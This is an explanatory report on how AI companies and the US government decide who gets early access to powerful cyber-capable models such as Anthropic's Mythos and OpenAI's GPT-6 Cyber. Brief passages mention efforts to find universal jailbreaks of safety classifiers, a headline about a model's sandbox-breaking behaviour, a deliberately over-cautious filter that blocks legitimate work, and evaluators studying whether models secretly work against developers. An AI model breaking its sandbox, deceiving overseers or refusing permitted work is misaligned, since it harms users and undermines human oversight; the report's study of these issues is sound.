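# Who should get early access to powerful AI systems, and how the criteria could be set

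## What does it mean to limit early access to an AI system?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about fifty selected organisations but not to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing*, the page that introduced the scheme, that it wanted to give defenders a head start.

Four terms cover most such arrangements. *General release* means that anyone who accepts the ordinary terms and pays the ordinary price can use the system. *Early access* means that selected people or organisations can use it before general release. *Limited access* means that only selected people or organisations can use it, and no date is set for general release. *Staged release* happens in steps, each of which reaches a wider group or makes more of the system's capability available.

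Real cases can fall under more than one of these. In *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to put Mythos Preview on general release, but hoped to deploy models of the same class widely once it had new safeguards. So the fifty organisations had limited access to that model and early access to its class. In late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), the company said it was making quick progress on the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that on 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release and gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who already had the Preview. Product labels don't help much to distinguish these arrangements. Anthropic called the April arrangement a "gated research preview", while Gerstenhaber (2026),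 announcing the same model for Google's cloud customers, called it a "Private Preview".

### Who, when, how much, and on what terms

Organisations can have quite different kinds of access to the same model, most obviously depending on who they are. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) lists the groups that a developer might treat differently: its own staff, governments and their AI safety institutes, outside auditors and business partners, researchers, and the general public.

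Timing also matters, especially when the model finds weaknesses that others could find with the same tool. The advantage that early access gives, called a *head start*, lasts only until others get access. For Mythos-class models it lasted nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June, if the arrival of Fable 5 ended it.

It is arguable whether it did, because the public did not get everything. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Certain requests to Fable 5 about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers) go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the filter was deliberately cautious and would also catch some legitimate scientific and security work. Anthropic has kept the arrangement in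 later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for the public model and 75.3% for the restricted one on one test of scientific work, and attributes the gap to the safeguards. So the public has more or less the same model outside the guarded subjects.

The remaining limits are in the terms of use. Security teams and life scientists who want Mythos 5.2 apply through verification programmes. These are examples of *trusted access programmes*, in which a company gives vetted users a capability that it withholds from others. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to watch for misuse. A developer can also restrict the purpose, as Anthropic did in April when it confined participants to defensive work. It can also revoke access, sometimes through no fault of the user. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time because of US export controls, and Anthropic restored it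 to a set of American organisations after the government approved.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) arranges such terms in tiers, with access narrowing as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow. Under this model, anonymous use is acceptable for deliberately weak educational systems, while stronger systems should require registration, identity checks and usage terms. Only vetted organisations should have access to frontier systems, and the developer should still be able to monitor, slow down, revoke, patch or retire them. A rule like this sets how strict the vetting should be at each tier, but not which of the organisations that pass should get access first.

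Price is also one of the terms of access, though nobody vets applicants for their ability to pay. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, compared with starting prices of $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reduced the cost for the first participants with up to $100 million in usage credits. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguishes between a system being available and being accessible. Even after general release, people may be free to use a model but lack the money, the hardware, a workable interface or support for their language.

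### Four reasons to restrict

Anthropic said it limited access because of the danger of misuse. A model that can find flaws for repair can also find them for attack, which makes it *dual use*, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful purposes. By the company's account, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and Nolan notes that one had been in a security-focused operating system for 27 years. If attackers had received the tool on the same day as defenders, they could have started exploiting such flaws before anyone repaired them. Deliberately giving defenders a capability earlier, or in fuller form, than likely attackers is usually called *differential access*. If preventing misuse is the reason for limiting access, the criteria more or less follow: whether the recipient will use the tool safely, whether it can protect the tool from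 theft, and how many people depend on the systems it protects.

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic limited access because it was short of computing power. Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs shared the worry about misuse, but he told Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, that Anthropic probably lacked the chips to serve such a large model at scale. White House officials raised concerns about both misuse and computing power when they objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*,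 reports the company's position that safety was its only motive.

The later release of Fable 5 doesn't settle whether computing power was short, because the company may have had enough all along or added some in the meantime. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* mentions new supply deals that would take time to add capacity. The answer matters for the criteria. If computing power is short, the problem is to decide where each hour of it does the most good, and a queue, an auction or a lottery might be a reasonable way to divide it. But none of those keeps a dangerous tool from a dangerous user, which is one reason why rules for scarce goods only partly apply to AI access.

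A developer may also hold a system back to test it. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* describes an emerging norm in which a period of evaluation is followed by a staggered release to trusted institutions. For testing, the best recipients are people who are good at finding faults and have no reason to keep quiet about them, which favours independent researchers over large customers. A varied group is also better, since fifty banks would presumably find many of the same problems.

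Anthropic denies limiting access for commercial advantage, so the argument that it does rests on incentives. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* points out that rivals, mainly Chinese makers of open models, distil expensive models soon after release and turn them into cheap commodities. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* adds that a laboratory could keep its best model and build products that nobody else can match, though this would probably wreck its income from selling access. Limiting access can also improve a laboratory's reputation. The computer scientist Paulo Shakarian told Nolan that the April scheme was good brand-building with the security chiefs of large firms.

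Profit can also be a reason to widen access. Kembery and Reed (2024) observe in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that a company may prefer wide access because it brings in more paying customers, even if it also helps malicious users. The first Mythos partners also included Google, which builds competing models. This fits a little awkwardly with a purely commercial explanation, although Google also offers Claude to its own cloud customers. Commercial criteria would favour big spenders and exclude rivals, and it is hard to see how a company could defend such criteria to those excluded.

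One restriction can serve several of these reasons at once. The policy writer Leicht argues that security worries, scarce computing power and government involvement reinforce one another in narrowing access to the strongest models. But the criteria then conflict. If a small university laboratory is very good at breaking AI systems but runs a poorly protected network, a developer that wants testers should admit it early, while one that fears theft should make it wait. When a restriction should end also depends on the reason for it. A restriction against misuse should lift when the safeguards work, one due to a shortage of computing power when new chips arrive, and one for testing when the results are in. Applicants who don't know which reason applies therefore can't tell what would change the decision.

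### Where the idea came from

OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that staff feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the model in four sizes, starting with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases it watched online forums for signs of misuse. Four research institutions got the larger versions early, by legal agreement or through a secure interface, to study bias, extremist use, detection of machine-written text and how readily people believe such text. In August OpenAI said their findings could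 still change its plan for releasing the full model.

Those findings were mixed. Readers gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further on four ideologies and got usable propaganda for each. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but it acknowledged that it could not see every threat, and without a comparison nobody can say whether the nine-month delay prevented anything. The delay was also becoming less effective, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2 themselves. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that some researchers thought OpenAI's approach prudent and others dismissed it. The article contrasts that episode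 with Mythos, where Anthropic could point to vulnerabilities already found.

OpenAI could not take back GPT-2's files once it had published them. Shevlane (2022) starts from this problem in *Structured Access*. A model is information that people can copy and alter, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information. Shevlane doubts that a developer can separate good uses from bad by choosing which information to disclose, because users end up knowing either too little to run the system at all or enough to do anything with it. For example, researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text with it as published, but anyone who found substitute code online could use it without restriction.

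*Structured access* places two kinds of control on a system, which preferably runs on the developer's own servers. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, when and how. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing those rules or building a copy without them. OpenAI took roughly this approach with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It approved users, sorted applications into generally safe, forbidden and case-by-case, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Shevlane notes that the motive was partly fear of misuse and partly commercial. On this account, GPT-2's release was not structured access, because nobody controlled what people did with the model after downloading it.

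Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's site, reachable by other programs through the cloud, downloadable, and fully open. More open access makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and concentrates less power in the developer, but it also gives the developer less control over the system. Leaks can happen even when the developer selects the users, because approved users can share a login or pass files to colleagues. The files of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers began its release with hosted access.

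By 2024 there were terms for describing different kinds of access to AI models, but few procedures for deciding who should get it. Kembery and colleagues worried that a single scale of access suggests that uses and risks grow evenly with openness. They proposed asking which groups get which style of access (such as chatting or further training) to which parts of a model. Kembery and Reed found that companies were making these choices ad hoc, opaquely and with little evidence. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, included restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as one. Kembery and Reed proposed a published "Responsible Access Policy" containing tests of what a model can do under each style of access, a risk profile for each category of user, and advance commitments about when to grant and revoke access. They worry that too much access can spread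 tools that nobody can recall, while too little slows safety research and leaves decisions about advanced AI with a few people. Neither paper had much data on real-world effects, which is one of their main complaints.

### Three questions to keep apart

Who decides on access is a separate question from who gets it, which attracts most of the attention. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where AI companies help choose which defenders may use the strongest tools. The companies would still hold this power if they gave more defenders access. Shevlane makes the point with a distinction from legal theory: being free to use a system as you like does not give you power over how others use it. A regulator or an independent body could hold that power while the company kept running the servers. The Economist would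 have elected leaders set how much risk to tolerate and then stay out of the technical evaluation.

A wrong choice about who gets early access can cause *third-party harm*, which falls on people who neither have access nor agreed to the arrangement. Suppose a vetted firm lets its login leak and a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital, harming its patients. Exclusion can also cause third-party harm, when a company without access leaves a flaw unrepaired and its customers lose their data.

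## Which organisations have AI companies admitted first, and on what grounds?

Anthropic named eleven partners when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose partners mainly by how many people depend on their software. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Anthropic and AWS gave priority to firms critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers (people who look after freely shared code) whose software and services affect hundreds of millions of users.

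If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer, including hospitals that never had access to the model, whereas giving one of those hospitals access would mostly protect that hospital. But far more than fifty organisations maintain widely used software, and Anthropic didn't explain how it had chosen among them or offer a general way to apply. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, while AWS told its customers that their account teams would contact any organisation on the list. Axios reported that other organisations spent the next two months privately lobbying Anthropic.

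The usage credits covered most of the early cost, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In return, partners were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and delivered it after 45. Three of the named partners (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also sell the model through their clouds. This is weak evidence that business ties influenced the selection, because the three would presumably have qualified anyway on the reach of their software, but outsiders cannot tell which ground decided it.

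In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that they came from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. It also said that each had to meet its security requirements before getting access, but didn't specify those requirements. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

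That number describes the partners Anthropic had already chosen and isn't an entry requirement, so a firm whose software serves 20 million people can't tell from it whether it could be admitted. Anthropic also didn't name any of the newcomers. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools of this kind, so even the larger programme reached well under one per cent of them.

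### What the count of ten thousand flaws can show

On 22 May Anthropic announced that, by its own and its partners' count, Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic credited the total to itself and its partners in one place, and to the partners alone in another. It gave a few examples instead of a full breakdown, because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Cloudflare, for example, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff judged the false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers.

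Anthropic published much more about a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Six independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. The model was therefore usually right that a flaw existed, but quite often overstated its severity. If the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it picked the sample at random. It's also unclear how well this rate applies to the partners' ten thousand findings, since the partners were examining their own code.

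Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. It was still early in the usual 90-day repair period, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. If repair is the bottleneck, early access does the most good at organisations with engineers to write the fixes, and a volunteer project may need paid help more than a better model.

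It is harder to establish whether someone would have found the flaws anyway. The best evidence in Anthropic's update comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6. Although the two searches covered different versions and may have involved different amounts of effort, the gap is large.

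Evidence on a later model suggests a smaller advantage. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic cited an unnamed security firm which reported that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model it tested. At least one rival model, then, could have found each of the rest. None of this evidence shows how many of the flaws attackers would have found and used, which we would need to know to estimate the harm prevented.

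### One model at two levels of safeguard

Since June the public Fable and the restricted Mythos have differed only in their *classifiers*, the separate AI systems that pass risky requests to an Opus model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the classifiers did this in fewer than 5% of sessions. It charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both versions.

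This approach restricts access to one capability and leaves most of the model open to everyone. Organisations outside the programme therefore miss out on less than they did in April, when they had no access to the model. *Made with Fable 5.1*, published by Anthropic, reports that the public version scored 55.8% on one coding test and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Approved users still have some restrictions. A security team with Mythos keeps the biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned for its biology programme to lift those safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

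Anthropic can also change which capabilities separate the versions without choosing new recipients. Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to search for software flaws, which Fable 5 could not. Requests to write *exploits* (code that uses a flaw to break in), to carry out *penetration testing* (simulated attacks) or to scan compiled programs still go to an Opus model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said the protection was as strong as before.

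All of this depends on the classifiers, because anyone who learns a reliable way around them has something close to the restricted model. Anthropic said that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal method, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The company doubts that it can rule such methods out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

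In August Anthropic added a third arrangement, in which customers receive the model's results but can't give it instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. Claude Security, a scanning product, runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic offers it to companies on its Enterprise plan, including those outside the vetting programme, so a commercial subscription replaces vetting as the condition for this narrower access. Organisations that help to secure open-source software can apply to a separate fund of $35 million in credits.

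Nationality became more important during the summer. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, as it had when it restored Mythos 5 after the export controls. The company said it was working with the US government to admit more organisations, both in the US and abroad.

### From invitation to application

In October Anthropic replaced much of this case-by-case selection with a programme to which any security team can apply. As of early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

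| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
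| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

These criteria are much more concrete than April's. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to security controls that become stricter with each tier. For Red Team Access, these include background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant login. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify if it has existed for a year, employs at least two certified testers, has public information about its services and can show a recent report, contract or client reference.

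Approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission, and those clients may see only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, but the company describes no appeal process.

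In the October version of the *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic also said it might refuse an organisation whose main business was not defensive or whose identity it could not confirm. It considered the laws of the country where an applicant operated, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over its access, and was more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. If the report about NATO is right, Anthropic does not exclude all such organisations. By early December it had removed this list of reasons, so new applicants know less about why they might be refused, although they know more about what evidence to send.

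For the models then on offer, Anthropic moved members of Project Glasswing into Specialized Access without a new review. An electricity company applying today doesn't qualify for that tier just by running critical infrastructure. It must also show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. There is a practical case for not interrupting work in progress, but it means that who holds the widest access in December still depends on a choice Anthropic made in April with little public explanation.

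Anthropic runs a second programme for life scientists, which it developed with the US government. It follows the same principle, giving researchers Mythos with safeguards suited to professional biology while keeping the other safeguards on. OpenAI also has a model for life-science customers, called GPT-Rosalind.

### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI chose from the start to vet individual researchers as well as organisations. Axios reported that by June it was giving approved defenders a less restricted version of its GPT-5.5 model to hunt for bugs, study malware and take apart the code used in attacks. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* directs organisations that want to join its current scheme, Daybreak, to an application form for "trusted access for cyber". Daybreak Blue is for defenders, and Daybreak Red is for authorised work that resembles an attack, such as penetration testing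 and exploit development.

On 5 November OpenAI gave a few approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it had trained to find exploitable weaknesses and write fixes for them. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the limit to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI would extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks, and that it gave all of them the older GPT-5.6 Cyber straight away. Customers who had already passed the vetting for Red still needed a further approval for the newest model, and the grounds for that approval are unclear. OpenAI may have been cautious, lacked computing power, or wanted to test the model on a few customers first.

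According to *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), on the directory site TrustList, Red customers must use single sign-on with multi-factor authentication, and GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. That is two and a half times the price of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic prices no higher than its public Fable 5.2. A high price can exclude a small security firm even if it passes the identity check. OpenAI has also announced a $1 billion initiative to support Daybreak members who protect infrastructure such as electricity and water, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarises reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch.

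OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Anthropic's figure of about 200 for Glasswing counts organisations, some of which have very large security teams, so the two figures can't be used to compare how open the schemes are.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI supported its approach with a count of flaws. Its researchers found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity, which is a stronger check than a model's own rating. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the system that runs most servers. According to The Indian Express, 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Because OpenAI's own staff did this work, it shows what the model can do but very little about what the selected customers have done with it.

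OpenAI limited the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations for a much shorter time. It began the rollout with them on 3 September and said that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get the model over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Selection therefore gave organisations a head start of days for most uses of Astra, but it still matters months later for access to the restricted cyber capabilities.

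### Outsiders admitted to check the system

Some outsiders get access so that they can look for faults in the system or in how its developer runs it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the task, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and may talk to the researchers responsible. By contrast, customers in Daybreak get a more permissive product.

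Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

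In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, welcomed OpenAI's agreements and called the partners credible, but argued that the agreements fall well short of that pledge. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. The engagements are also short, with four months for Apollo's team of six and six weeks for Transluce. None of the four partners is checking whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

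Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the same complaint. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, given Altman's pledge. OpenAI says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and calls the agreements a first phase. It presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that US technology companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

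The critics seem to be right about the facts. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed, and limits on conversations and internal messages are hard to reconcile with employee-level access. The publication rules are better than one might expect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

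Evaluators need skill and security, as customers do, but the criteria for choosing them should also include enough independence to report bad news. Mowshowitz's blog cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Such work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reassurance than a report from an evaluator that OpenAI had neither chosen nor considered buying.

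### The criteria in use

The table covers how companies selected customers. "Published" means applicants could read the criterion, even if the company kept some discretion in applying it.

| Criterion | How the companies used it | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the systems defended | Anthropic favoured widely used software in April and added more infrastructure providers in June | Yes, but with no minimum and no ranking |
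| Security capacity | Both companies require secure logins; Anthropic's higher tiers add background checks and controlled devices | Anthropic mentioned requirements in June and gave details in October |
| Identity | Anthropic checks photo ID or business registration; OpenAI vets researchers and organisations | Yes for Anthropic; in part for OpenAI |
| Purpose | Both separate defensive work from authorised attack testing | Yes |
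| Nationality | Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations at first | In part: Anthropic disclosed the limit but no list of eligible countries |
| Commercial relationship | Anthropic's Enterprise customers can run Mythos scans without separate vetting | Yes for that product; never as a ground for choosing Glasswing partners |
| Earlier admission | Anthropic moved Glasswing members to its top tier without a new review | Yes |

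## How have governments taken part in choosing who gets access?

The US government influenced who got access before it had a formal role in the choice. White House officials objected to Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos Preview. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It had earlier made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements covered testing but not the choice of other users. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a formal role in that choice. Anthropic announced its second group of Glasswing partners the same day.

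### The order, step by step

The text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Federal agencies had 60 days to build a procedure with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at hacking, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive US systems, decides after consulting other officials.
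3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together select the *trusted partners*, the organisations that receive early access to the model.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although some news reports described them as coming before public release. The partners' head start begins afterwards, and the order does not limit its length. So the government could have access to a model for a month before selected companies do, and those companies could have it for several more months before anyone else.

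The order is vague about who the partners should be, though their access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A separate section directs the Department of Homeland Security to make security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organizations are very different from the large technology companies that Anthropic named in April. The order gives officials no guidance on choosing between, for example, a rural hospital and the company that makes its software.

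Section 3, which contains the whole procedure, does not authorise compulsory licensing or permits for new models, so a developer can legally skip all four steps. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. An organisation that asks to become a partner and gets no answer therefore can't sue under it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says that major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

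### The June interventions

Ten days after the order, the government used a compulsory power instead. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the directive that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic on 12 June. The directive ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited national security and a suspected *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards), though it and the company disagreed about the jailbreak. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it would have been difficult to separate them by nationality.

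According to SC Magazine UK, many experts found the restrictions understandable, given what an attacker could do with a jailbroken model. But Mayur Upadhyaya, chief executive of the software company APIContext, told the magazine that a rule based on nationality is very hard to apply because large organisations have developers, suppliers and customers in many countries. Nationality is also a crude measure of risk. The directive barred engineers who had helped build the models but would have allowed an American criminal to keep a subscription to Fable 5.

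The government later relaxed the ban. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that both models were available again by early August, after the company and the government worked to strengthen their security.

The government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes a news report that Altman told staff on 25 June that the government would approve access to the model customer by customer. OpenAI launched it the next day for a small group. The company's statement, reproduced in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), says that it limited the launch at the government's request and had shared the participants' names. It's unclear whether the government approved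 each customer or only received their names. Altman called the limit "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI went ahead on 9 July, giving the selected customers a 13-day head start.

Some of the president's allies also disliked the restrictions. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that the restrictions could undercut the strategy of winning the global AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

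On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's frontier models. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

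The denial may be legally accurate, but a company that had watched the government force Anthropic's models off the market would have good reason to accept a request. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, predicted that taking part would be close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. If a company had ignored an objection to a particular partner and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that requests are voluntary, but there is no public example. In the terms for its top tier of cyber access, Anthropic now confirms part of the July report by saying that it reviews each application with the US government, but it doesn't say whether the government has a veto.

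### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the procedure the order called for by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later without describing the procedure, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August the White House went over the procedure with a group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini's sources said some smaller companies also attended. Semafor later reported that smaller and open-source developers had generally been left out.

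The framework's known contents come from unnamed people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered frontier model must be closed (available only through its developer's service), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework reportedly does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the government's 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify.

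Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people who described the exemption for open models, which anyone can download and run. They note that open models did not yet match the best American ones. Exempting a model that is already open makes some sense, because nobody can recall the copies. But a review before release could still make a difference. If a developer published an open model with hacking skills close to those of Mythos, everyone would get it on the same day, and the trusted partners would lose any head start they had. Mowshowitz expected open models to reach that level within a year or so.

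In early September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules. A company that has read the rules can prepare a model for review months ahead, while one that hasn't must guess whether they cover it at all. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies were also confused about how to become trusted partners, a status it called perhaps one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America".

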